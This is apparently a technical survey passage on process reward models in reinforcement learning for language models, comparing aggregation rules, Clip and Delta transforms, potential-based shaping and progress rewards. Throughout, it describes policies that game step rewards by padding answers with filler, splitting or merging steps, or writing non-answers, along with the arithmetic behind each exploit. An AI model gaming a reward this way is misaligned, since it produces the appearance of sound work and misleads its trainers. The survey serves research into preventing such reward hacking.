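The direct gain from such splitting is small. If one step is wrong in both versions, going from 19 to 39 steps raises the fraction of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds 0.011 to the reward. But if every answer in a group gets the same verdict and half the answers use each version, normalisation gives the long answers an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. Those are the same advantages that right and wrong answers get from an outcome reward when a group is evenly split between them.

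### A direct test against the minimum

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It studies test-time reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the questions it is about to answer, without being given the correct answers. The usual reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. This goes wrong on multiple-choice questions because different mistakes often lead to the same option, and the reward then reinforces that option if it wins the majority. The paper's method, PROSE, rewards the reasoning instead.

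The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as the policy and trained it on the five-option version of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Med-PRM, an 8-billion-parameter medical PRM, estimated the probability that each step was correct. For each question, the policy wrote 32 answers, an aggregation rule combined each answer's step scores into one reward, and GRPO updated the policy.

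PROSE also has a format rule that gives a response zero reward unless a program can extract a final choice from it. Med-PRM scores only the steps, so a policy could otherwise get a high reward without answering.

One run used the minimum and the other used the mean. Everything else was the same.

| Aggregation rule | Reward late in training | Accuracy compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
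| Mean | Close to 1.0 | 0.9 points lower |
| Minimum | About 0.73 to 0.75 | 8.5 points higher |

Accuracy is the average over 16 sampled answers per question. The main results for the minimum imply a gain of 8.8 points, from 63.6% before training to 72.4% after. With the mean, the reward was almost at its maximum, but the policy was slightly less accurate than before training.

The poor result with the mean can't simply be due to a useless PRM, because the same PRM produced a large improvement with the minimum.

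It is less clear how the policy gamed the mean. Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. This is possible because an answer with one step at 0.4 and the rest at 1.0 needs 30 steps to reach a mean of 0.98, which fits within the 2,048-token limit. But the policy could also have replaced its doubtful steps with bland ones that score near 1, without adding length. The comparison tracks accuracy and reward, which look the same in both cases. Step counts would help distinguish the two explanations.

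One dataset and one scorer are also too few to establish how often the mean fails or whether the minimum is generally safe. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited the minimum by writing a single line that gave no answer, and PROSE's format rule would have scored that line zero. The format rule may therefore partly explain the good result.

Results beyond this one comparison also support the minimum. Across four medical datasets, it raised the Llama model's average accuracy from 63.5% to 74.0%, while the majority-vote reward reached 67.1%. It helped less with a small policy, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For that model, using Med-PRM to pick the best of 16 answers gave 63.3% on average, compared with 61.4% for a majority vote after training with PROSE.

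### Mixing the mean with an outcome reward

PROSE had no known answers to check against. Most mathematics training does, and Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, combined the two kinds of reward. *Save the Good Prefix* tested a simplified version, in which an answer with mean step score $m$ and outcome reward $c$ earns

$$\lambda m + (1-\lambda)\,c .$$

Zou and colleagues also include the PRM's score for the answer as a whole.

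The outcome reward limits what padding can achieve, but the limit depends on $\lambda$. A wrong answer earns more than a right one if its mean step score is higher by more than $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. *Save the Good Prefix* set $\lambda$ to 0.8, so the margin is 0.25. A wrong answer made of easy steps averaging 0.95 then earns 0.76, while a right answer averaging 0.65 earns 0.72.

A second gap appears on hard problems, where every answer in a group may be wrong. The outcome reward is then the same for all of them and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, so the mean step score determines every advantage, as it did in the medical experiment.

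Studies of the mixture have reported conflicting results. Zou and colleagues reported gains over a rule-based reward on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 77.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 89.6% to 94.8% for a stronger policy distilled from DeepSeek-R1. More weight on the PRM seemed to help, as the first policy's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.8% when the weight was raised from 0.1 to 0.8. *Save the Good Prefix* found the opposite for all three of its policies, using average scores over eight mathematics benchmarks.

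| Policy | Outcome reward alone | Mean step score and outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% |

The choice of PRM probably explains some of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues got their large gains with a PRM they built for long reasoning traces. When they used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which *Save the Good Prefix* also used, MATH500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only to 74.8%. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 32.7% to 32.4%.

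Accuracy alone doesn't show whether these policies padded their answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also examined length. Following Zou and colleagues, it added the average step score to the outcome reward. Despite the outcome reward, the answers grew uncontrollably as the policy produced wordy, repetitive steps to raise its average. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, quickly fell towards zero.

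### Dividing or charging each step

The methods so far give the whole answer one reward. Gao and colleagues describe a variant called length normalisation, which keeps separate step rewards but divides each by the number of steps $K$ in the finished answer:

$$r_k' = \frac{r_k}{K} .$$

These rewards add up to the mean, but they create a different incentive because PPO judges each step by the return from that step onwards. Suppose the policy has finished the shirt answer and adds "That completes the order", which scores 0.3. The mean falls from 0.75 to 0.66. But the filler's own return is 0.3/5 = 0.06, and stopping would have added no reward, so the filler gets a positive advantage. The loss appears in the earlier steps' returns, because their rewards shrink as $K$ grows, and training discourages those steps instead. Judging steps by their returns assumes that later actions can't change rewards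 already earned, which is false when rewards are divided by the final step count.

Dividing by step count can also push a policy toward fewer steps when the algorithm subtracts a group average from each step reward, as Rahman and colleagues found when their policies packed whole solutions into one step.

Gao and colleagues tested length normalisation on the solutions they had padded by hand, but did not train a policy with it. Normalisation avoided the huge returns that summing gave for nonsense steps and for a repeated middle step, but it failed when they repeated the final sentence enough times. This fits the rule for the mean, because nonsense tends to score below average, while a correct statement of the answer can score above it.

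They also tested a per-step penalty, which did worse, as the padded solutions in the previous section showed. Their text calls the penalty constant, but the formula in their appendix multiplies it by the step's position:

$$r_k' = r_k - k\,c .$$

A constant per-step penalty never discourages filler steps that score above it. With the growing penalty, adding a step to an $n$-step answer increases the total penalty by $(n+1)c$, so padding eventually stops raising the reward. If $c$ is 0.02 and fillers score 0.9, this happens at about 45 steps. But a problem that needs 60 steps gets the same penalty, so the policy would score higher by cutting its solution short. Whichever version the experiments used, the penalty was too small to stop padding over the range tested.

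### Standardising scores within a group

Standardising step scores over a group of answers, as *DeepSeekMath* does using the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, remains common. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) normalises the rewards of reasoning segments this way under GRPO, and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) does the same for the actions of agents that use graphical interfaces.

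If the algorithm then sums the standardised scores, an answer with $n_i$ steps and mean score $m_i$ has a total of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} \frac{r_{i,k}-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{n_i\,(m_i-\mu)}{\sigma} .$$

The step count is a multiplier again, so an answer gains from being longer if its mean step score is above the group's and from being shorter if it is below. Under a plain mean, forty steps averaging 0.8 get the same reward as four steps with that average.

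Subtracting $\mu$ might seem to limit itself, since $\mu$ rises as fillers spread through the group. Dividing by $\sigma$ undoes much of that. Suppose that fillers make up a fraction $f$ of all steps and share one score, and that the remaining steps share a lower one. The standardised scores are

$$\text{filler: } \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad \text{other steps: } -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}} .$$

After normalising, the size of the gap between the two scores no longer matters. When half the steps are fillers, each filler counts as +1 and each mathematical step as −1, whether the fillers score 0.95 against 0.75 or 0.76 against 0.75. When 90% are fillers, each filler still counts as +0.33, but each mathematical step counts as −3. The policy then gains more by dropping mathematical steps than by adding fillers.

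Gao and colleagues trained their small Qwen policy this way, alongside the outcome reward. The method seemed harmless after two epochs, when accuracy on MATH under greedy decoding was 29.66%, within a point of a full run on the outcome reward alone. Accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch and ended at 12.36% after the fifth, about half the untrained model's accuracy. Sampling accuracy fell from 27.14% to 12.84% over the same three epochs. The arithmetic above is one possible explanation for the delayed collapse, because the penalty on ordinary steps becomes severe only once fillers dominate.

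### Weighting some steps more than others

A plain mean gives every step the same weight. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, replace it with what they call step attention, after the mechanism that language models use to weigh words against one another. The weights come from a fixed formula with no trained parameters. Each step, numbered from $i = 0$, gets a value that combines its score $p_i$ with a bonus for coming early:

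$$Q_i = p_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{i+1}} .$$

The reward for an $n$-step answer is then

$$\frac{1}{n\,\ln(n+e)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Q_iQ_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Q_iQ_k/T)} ,$$

where $T$, set to 0.3, controls how concentrated the weights are. The double sum divided by $n$ is a weighted average of the step scores, and $\ln(n+e)$ is a divisor that grows slowly with the number of steps.

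Applied to the shirt answer, the formula gives these rewards:

| Version of the shirt answer | Mean | *Step-GRPO* reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Padding | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Splitting | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Merging | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Mistake corrected | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Because of the divisor, padding and splitting now lower the reward. Merging raises it by much more than correcting the mistake does, because steps with high scores get high weights. The wrong subtraction carries about 1% of the weight, compared with 25% in the plain mean, so the policy has almost no incentive to fix it. Something other than the step scores has to reward getting the answer right, and *Step-GRPO* does this by weighting format, correctness and step scores in the ratio 1:4:3.

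Training with the combination raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 28.7% to 36.7% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and cut its average answer there from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. Li and colleagues also compared step attention with the minimum, mean and maximum on a second policy. Answers kept getting longer under those three rules, whereas step attention shortened them later in training and gave the best final accuracy.

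The weights may have done little to shorten the answers. The divisor alone favours short ones, and the comparison doesn't include a plain mean with the same divisor.

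## Do capping scores and taking differences stop the padding?

After summed step scores ruined their training run, Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes, Clip and Delta. Both transform the step scores before PPO adds them up, without changing the PRM or the algorithm. Clip caps the scores so that good steps add nothing to the total and weak steps lower it. Delta takes the differences between neighbouring scores, so most of the sum cancels. Both are meant to put an upper bound on the total, so that a policy can't raise it indefinitely by writing more steps.

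### Capping the scores

Clip uses a threshold $\eta$ and replaces each step score $r$ with

$$r' = \min(r - \eta,\ 0) .$$

A step that scores $\eta$ or more gets 0, and a step that scores less gets its score minus $\eta$. With $\eta$ at 0.85, the four steps of the shirt answer get 0, −0.05, −0.45 and 0, which total −0.50.

The formula needs both the cap and the subtraction. A filler step scored 0.95 would still gain 0.1 if the formula only subtracted 0.85, and 0.85 if it only capped scores at 0.85. With both, the filler's reward and advantage are 0. Fillers that score below $\eta$ have a negative advantage. The emoji and one-word steps at the end of Gao and colleagues' padded answer scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so with $\eta = 0.85$ each would lower the answer's total reward by between 0.65 and 0.73.

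The totals for the shirt answer depend on where the threshold sits:

| Version of the shirt answer | $\eta = 0.5$ | $\eta = 0.85$ | $\eta = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Padding | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Splitting | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| Merging | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Mistake corrected | 0 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

Correcting the mistake is now the best edit in every column, and padding adds no reward. Gao and colleagues describe a suitable threshold as one that gives most steps 0 and makes only low-scoring steps negative, but they don't report the value they used. Anyone applying Clip to another PRM has to find a new threshold, because some PRMs give higher scores than others. If $\eta$ is too low, say 0.3, even the wrong subtraction gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the PRM. If it is too high, Clip penalizes ordinary correct steps.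 At $\eta = 1$, Clip is the same as subtracting 1 from every score.

The merging row shows the main side effect. Each step below the threshold adds a penalty, so joining two of them into one removes a penalty even when the mathematics is the same. Twenty steps that each score 0.80 receive a total penalty of 1.0, while a single step that contains the same work and also scores 0.80 receives a penalty of 0.05. Policies trained by Rahman and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues found a similar shortcut, packing whole solutions into one step when other formulas happened to favour short answers.

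A policy can also avoid penalties by not attempting the problem. The highest possible total under Clip is 0, and a policy can reach it by writing one safe sentence. The outcome reward therefore has to outweigh the penalties for an attempt. Gao and colleagues gave it a weight of 5, so an attempt that loses 0.50 in penalties, like the shirt answer, has a higher expected total than the safe sentence if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. But if a hard problem takes 30 steps, each scoring 0.2 below the threshold, the penalties add up to 6. That is more than the outcome reward, so the safe sentence gets a higher total even if the policy is certain to solve the problem.

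Even though Clip removes the direct reward for a filler, padding might still raise the total indirectly by making the PRM misjudge the real steps. The table holds the scores of the real steps fixed, but Rahman and colleagues observed that their PRM got worse at judging solutions as they grew longer, and caught only a few of the wrong steps. If two fillers that themselves add nothing to the total lifted the wrong subtraction's score from 0.4 to 0.5, the total under Clip would improve from −0.50 to −0.40.

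### Subtracting the next score

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the step after it. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because Gao and colleagues considered the outcome reward enough guidance for it. For an answer with $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1, \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1, \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

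| Step of the shirt answer | Score | Delta reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of three shirts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2. Size of the discount | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3. Wrong subtraction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4. Adding delivery | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The individual rewards look strange. Step 2 gets 0.4 because the step after it is bad. But PPO judges a step by its return, and in the return the strange parts cancel. For any step $t$ before the last one,

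$$G_t = (r_t - r_{t+1}) + (r_{t+1} - r_{t+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_t .$$

Every score after $r_t$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these scores cancel, which is called telescoping. The step scores therefore contribute only $r_t$ to the return from step $t$, no matter how many steps follow. The total for the whole answer is the return from step 1, which is the first step's score, 0.9 here and never more than 1.

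The proof relies on there being no discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the return becomes

$$G_t = r_t - (1-\gamma)\left(r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{K-2-t}\, r_{K-1}\right),$$

so good later steps slightly lower the returns of earlier ones.

PRIME's rewards also telescope, but they subtract the previous estimate, so a step gets a positive reward when it raises the estimate. Delta subtracts the next score instead. This also distinguishes Delta from potential-based shaping, an older method of adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

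### What the Delta update optimises

Delta's total is bounded, but it is a poor guide to what the policy learns. All five versions of the shirt answer begin with a step that scores 0.9, so they all total 0.9, including the version with the mistake corrected. If training really maximised this total, the policy would learn nothing from the PRM except to write a good opening step.

Training doesn't maximise the total reward under Delta. The argument for this is derived from Theorem 1 in Gao and colleagues' appendix, which states the returns above. When PPO updates the policy's choice of step $k$, it counts only the rewards from step $k$ onwards. This is normally harmless, because a step can't affect earlier rewards. Under Delta, however, the reward for step $k-1$ contains $-r_k$, which depends on a step the policy hasn't yet written when it finishes step $k-1$. In the total, this $-r_k$ cancels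 the $+r_k$ in the reward for step $k$, but PPO leaves out the earlier reward when it updates step $k$, so only $+r_k$ remains.

Write $a_k$ for step $k$, $s_k$ for the problem and the steps before it, and $C$ for the weighted outcome reward. Before any baseline, the update then follows

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \nabla \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\,(r_k + C) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi(a_K \mid s_K)\, C ,$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the direction that makes step $k$ more likely. The true gradient of the expected total would contain $r_1$ but none of the later scores. So Delta weighs each step, except the last, by its own score and by whether the answer turns out right. In effect it uses a discount factor of 0 for the step scores and 1 for the outcome reward.

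This mismatch makes Delta useful, because otherwise the PRM's scores would have no effect after step 1. But it also leaves an incentive to write filler, which the bound on the total doesn't reveal. Suppose that at position 3 the policy writes the wrong subtraction half the time, which scores 0.4, and the filler "We should keep this discount in mind" the other half, which scores 0.95. Their returns from the step scores are also 0.4 and 0.95. The baseline is then 0.675, so the filler has an advantage of +0.275 and the subtraction −0.275. Even if the subtraction were correct and scored 0.9, the filler would still have an advantage of +0.025.

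That is still a big improvement on a plain sum, where the filler's advantage is its full score of 0.95. Under Delta, a filler gains only the difference between its score and the usual score at that point, so a string of junk steps scoring 0.12 no longer accumulates any gain. But the policy still favors safe steps over risky ones, and the same choice comes up again after each filler.

Delta also creates a small incentive to keep writing after the answer is complete. If the policy stops at step 4, that step's score doesn't count because it is the last. If the policy adds "That completes the order", step 4 is no longer the last and its return rises from 0 to 0.9. The total stays at 0.9, because the reward for step 3 drops from 0.4 to −0.5. But the policy wrote step 3 earlier, so the update doesn't count that drop against the decision to continue. This assumes that the line break closing step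 4 is part of step 4. If it is part of the next step, the incentive appears only when at least two more steps follow. Either way, one decision to continue gains at most one step score, but the policy can make such a gain again after the next step.

### When a step's own score is enough

How much the preference for safe steps matters depends on what the scores measure. Suppose each score were exactly the policy's chance of reaching the right answer from that point. A filler step would leave this chance unchanged, so its score would equal the average score of the steps the policy might have written there, and its advantage would be zero. A step that made progress would score above that average, and a mistake would score below it. Weighing each step by its own score would then be close to ideal. This weighting works less well with a PRM that measures correctness, because true but useless remarks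 are safer than steps that attempt something difficult.

Gao and colleagues' PRM falls between the two, because its hard labels count a step as good if any of eight continuations succeeds. If the completer succeeds from a step 30% of the time, that step gets a good label 94% of the time. At 80%, it almost always gets one. A step that lifts the chance of success from 30% to 80% therefore barely raises the score. The completer was also a 7-billion-parameter model, which can often finish a solution correctly when a smaller policy could not.

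A rollout that Cheng and colleagues print shows a strength and a weakness of Delta. It has three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six of solution. The thinking steps score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the first solution step scores 0.90. Several later steps are wrong and have negative scores. Under a plain sum, the first solution step has a return of −0.17, because its return includes those negative scores, while the opening thinking step has a return of 2.54. Delta would give the solution step its own 0.90, which is clearly fairer. But it would still reward all three thinking steps and punish the mistakes, the same pattern that taught Cheng and colleagues' policy to leave out the solution. With Delta, only the outcome reward would teach the policy to include a solution.

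*VeriGate* (2026) argues that a step can look good in isolation without helping to reach a solution, while an uncertain step can make a correct solution possible. Its method therefore keeps summing the scores of later steps as extra evidence of whether a step was useful. The argument has some force against Delta, although Delta also accounts for what happens later by including the outcome reward in each step's return. But summing later scores means that later steps again add to the returns of earlier ones, which is how the padding started.

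### Applying both

Gao and colleagues also combined the fixes, applying Clip and then Delta. With $\eta$ at 0.85, the clipped scores of the shirt answer are 0, −0.05, −0.45 and 0. Taking differences gives rewards of 0.05, 0.40, −0.45 and 0, so the return from each step equals its clipped score.

Combining Clip and Delta fixes a weakness in each. Clipped scores are never positive, so the model can't earn reward by continuing past the end of the answer, as it can under Delta alone. Delta stops penalties from accumulating across steps. Under Clip alone, the first step of a 30-step solution is also penalized for every later step, which gives the model a reason to avoid long problems. With Delta added, each step is penalized only for its own score.

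The step scores still favor safe steps, but less strongly. At position 3, the filler's return is now 0, compared with −0.45 for the wrong subtraction, but a correct subtraction scoring 0.9 also gets 0. The policy therefore has no incentive to choose filler over good work, only over work that the PRM would score below the threshold. When any real attempt is likely to score that low, writing something harmless still gives a better return from the step scores.

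### The training runs

Gao and colleagues first tested both fixes on the solutions they had padded by hand. With either fix, the return did not grow with the padding, and under Clip it kept falling as the repeated pattern got longer. Delta was certain to pass this test because its total depends only on the first step's score, and none of the three kinds of padding changed the first step.

The real test was training, in the same setup in which plain summing had failed. Accuracy on the MATH test set after five epochs was:

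| Training | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome reward and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome reward and both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both fixes prevented the collapse. Their runs ended with greedy accuracy at least 19 points above the run that used plain sums with the same PRM, a difference too large to be due to chance.

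It is less clear whether the step scores then taught the policy anything. Compared with the outcome reward alone, greedy accuracy changed by −0.28 points with Clip, +0.10 with Delta and +0.86 with both. Nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model came from the outcome reward. Sampling accuracy was more encouraging, rising by about a point in each case.

We also can't be sure the padding stopped. Gao and colleagues plot the number of steps for the untreated run but don't report it for the runs with Clip or Delta. Normal accuracy rules out padding heavy enough to crowd out the solution, but answers could still contain a few harmless fillers in the middle or, as Delta's incentives might lead us to expect, extra lines after the end.

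### Six models

The team then trained six policies with the outcome reward plus step scores transformed by both Clip and Delta, and six more with the outcome reward alone. In each group, three policies had 1.5 billion parameters and three had 7 billion. Each PRM started from the same model as the policy it scored. The table gives the change in MATH accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the transformed step scores. The last column is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is right.

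| Policy | Greedy decoding | Sampling | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.86 | +1.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | +0.68 | +1.84 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | +0.44 | +0.41 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | +0.40 | +1.78 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | −0.42 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | +0.22 | +1.27 | +0.14 |

The changes in greedy accuracy are small enough to be noise. The test set has 5,000 problems, so the largest gain is 43 problems and the one loss is 21. For a model near 31%, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 0.65 points, not counting variation between training runs. Gao and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report the spread over repeated runs. Runs can vary a lot when training uses a PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which took its training method from Cheng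 and colleagues, repeated each configuration with three random seeds. In one configuration that combined PRM scores with an outcome reward, one run failed before saving its first checkpoint, while the other two got further.

The sampling column is better evidence, because all six changes are positive and average 1.2 points. On GSM8K the sampling changes were smaller, between 0 and 0.83 points, but none was negative. So the step scores probably helped a little. The chance of getting at least one right answer in 16, shown in the last column, hardly moved, so the policies seem to have improved by solving much the same problems more reliably. Sampling accuracy also moved closer to greedy accuracy in most cases, as you would expect if training had made the policies' choices less random.

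A change that took much less work had effects of about the same size. Gao and colleagues trained the smallest policy with the outcome reward alone and compared two ways of filling a batch of 8,192 answers. Sampling eight answers to each of 1,024 questions, instead of one answer to each of 8,192, raised greedy accuracy by 0.46 points and sampling accuracy by 1.23 points. Adding step scores, by contrast, requires a trained PRM. Before labelling any steps for theirs, the team sampled 16 answers per question and kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers.

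### Later tests

Later studies of this problem have often compared other formulas. Cheng and colleagues tested the minimum against the plain sum, without Clip or Delta. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) cite Gao and colleagues on reward hacking but don't test their fixes either. They did see the same underlying failure with different training data and a different algorithm. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using an ordinary PRM's scores and no outcome reward, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the answers became long and almost entirely repetitive.

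Like Clip, the reward they proposed instead never gives a step more than zero. Training with it stayed stable without any outcome reward, and the model reached 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% with the ordinary PRM. This is at best indirect support for Clip, because they also trained their reward model differently.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested Delta directly in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, but they scored existing solutions rather than training a policy. Under Delta, 13.5% of the solutions were wrong but had the highest total reward for their question.

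## Can step rewards be added without changing which answer is best?

Agents collected bonus rewards at the expense of the task long before anyone trained language models with step rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

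In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the case to an agent moving along a row of positions. Every move subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and a move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gains 2 and loses 1, so an agent that keeps doing this can eventually collect more than 100 without reaching the goal.

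Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and step scores are a form of it. Giving each bonus only once would keep bonuses from accumulating, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this can still change which rollout gets the highest total reward.

### Rewarding a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

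$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) .$$

For a written answer, $s_t$ is the problem plus the steps before step $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ also includes step $t$. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 per position, so moving forward adds 3 to the reward and moving back subtracts 3. These changes cancel when the agent goes back and forth, leaving a total reward of −2.

Adding up the shaping rewards from step $t$ to the end of an $n$-step answer gives

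$$\sum_{k=t}^{n} \gamma^{k-t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \gamma^{\,n-t+1}\,\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_t) .$$

The potentials in between cancel, as the scores do under Delta. The remaining $-\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on what the policy wrote before step $t$, so it shifts the return of every possible next step by the same amount and doesn't change which step has the highest return.

If the other remaining term, $\Phi(s_{n+1})$, can vary, the policy can increase its reward by ending its answer in a state with a high potential. Suppose that the potential starts at zero and then equals the latest PRM score, and that $\gamma = 1$. The shirt answer's shaping rewards then total 0.9, the score of its last step. Adding a closing remark scored 0.97 would raise the total to 0.97 without fixing the mistake.

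The standard remedy is to set the final potential to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one to subtract its potential. Implementations can miss this. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model's rating of the reasoning as the potential, and its shaping rewards add up to the rating of the finished response. The policy can influence that rating, so canceling the intermediate potentials doesn't by itself guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

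*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the final potential is zero and only success is rewarded, every rollout that misses the goal gets the same return. An answer that goes wrong on its last line then gets no more total reward than nonsense. The paper therefore does not set final potentials to zero, giving up the guarantee that shaping won't change which answer is best in exchange for faster learning.

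### What filler earns

If a filler step leaves the potential at $\varphi$, its shaping reward is

$$\gamma\varphi - \varphi = -(1-\gamma)\varphi .$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the filler step's shaping reward is zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varphi = 0.8$, it is $-0.08$. But the filler also delays the later shaping rewards, which changes their total from $-\varphi$ to $-\gamma\varphi$. The total shaping return is therefore still $-\varphi$, the same as without the filler. The delay to the outcome reward is what discourages filler here, since that reward loses a tenth of its value with each extra step.

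*SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount factor depend on length and reports better results across several benchmarks with far fewer tokens. The cancellation above assumes a fixed $\gamma$, so it isn't guaranteed to hold when the discount varies.

The filler step's own PRM score doesn't change the return either. If it scores 0.95 after a step that scored 0.8, it gains 0.15 immediately, and the steps after it lose 0.15 in total. Delta, the differencing rule from Gao and colleagues, subtracts the next step's score, whereas shaping subtracts the previous step's. In the table, $\gamma$ is 1 and the potentials are PRM scores, with zero before the first step and after the last.

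| Step of the shirt answer | Score | Shaping reward | Return under shaping | Return under Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of three shirts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2. Size of the discount | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3. Wrong subtraction | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4. Adding delivery | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Under Delta, the policy can raise the return from step 3 by writing a better or safer step. Under shaping, that return is minus the score of step 2, which is already fixed when the policy writes step 3. Shaping gives the policy no incentive to pad and no lasting incentive to write good steps.

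Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain learners make the same updates whether they receive shaping rewards or start with the potentials as their initial value estimates, so good potentials give them a head start. PPO's value network might benefit in a similar way, but GRPO has no value network. If GRPO gives each rollout one total reward, shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a question, and subtracting the group average removes it.

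### Progress under a second model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by its progress, which is how much it changes the chance of success. They measure that chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. Suppose the prover solves the shirt problem 80% of the time after step 2 and 10% after the wrong subtraction. The subtraction's progress is then −0.7. The filler "We should keep this discount in mind" leaves the chance at 80%, so its progress is zero.

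Training judges step $t$ by

$$Q(s_{t+1}) + \alpha\left[\,p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)\,\right],$$

where $Q$ is the policy's own chance of reaching the right answer, $p$ is the prover's, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The term in brackets looks like a shaping reward with $\gamma = 1$, but Setlur and colleagues count only the step's own progress and leave out the progress of later steps. If they added those in, everything would cancel except the final outcome and $p(s_t)$, and the progress reward would amount to a second helping of the outcome reward. Leaving them out lets the prover influence what the policy learns, but the method then loses the guarantee.

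The prover has to differ from the policy, because the policy's own progress adds nothing to an ordinary policy-gradient update. It also has to be only moderately good, because a very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, so no step seems to matter. If a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%, a prover that takes the best of four attempts by the policy improves from 34% to 59%, but one that takes the best of 32 improves only from 97% to just under 100%. In tests of search at answering time, the four-attempt prover did best for a small Gemma model.

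Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step by the prover's chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it. The policy learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This line got a high reward because a capable prover can usually solve a problem after it, although the prover would have done just as well without it. Training got stuck on this behavior even though correct answers would have earned more reward.

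Scoring filler steps at zero progress doesn't always remove the incentive to write them, because training compares each step with the alternatives. If the policy is weaker than the prover, its typical step has negative progress as measured by the prover, so a filler step at zero is better than average. If the policy is stronger, its steps have positive progress on average, and filler tends to score below them. In the reinforcement learning runs, the provers became weaker than the policies within a few updates, which may have helped discourage filler.

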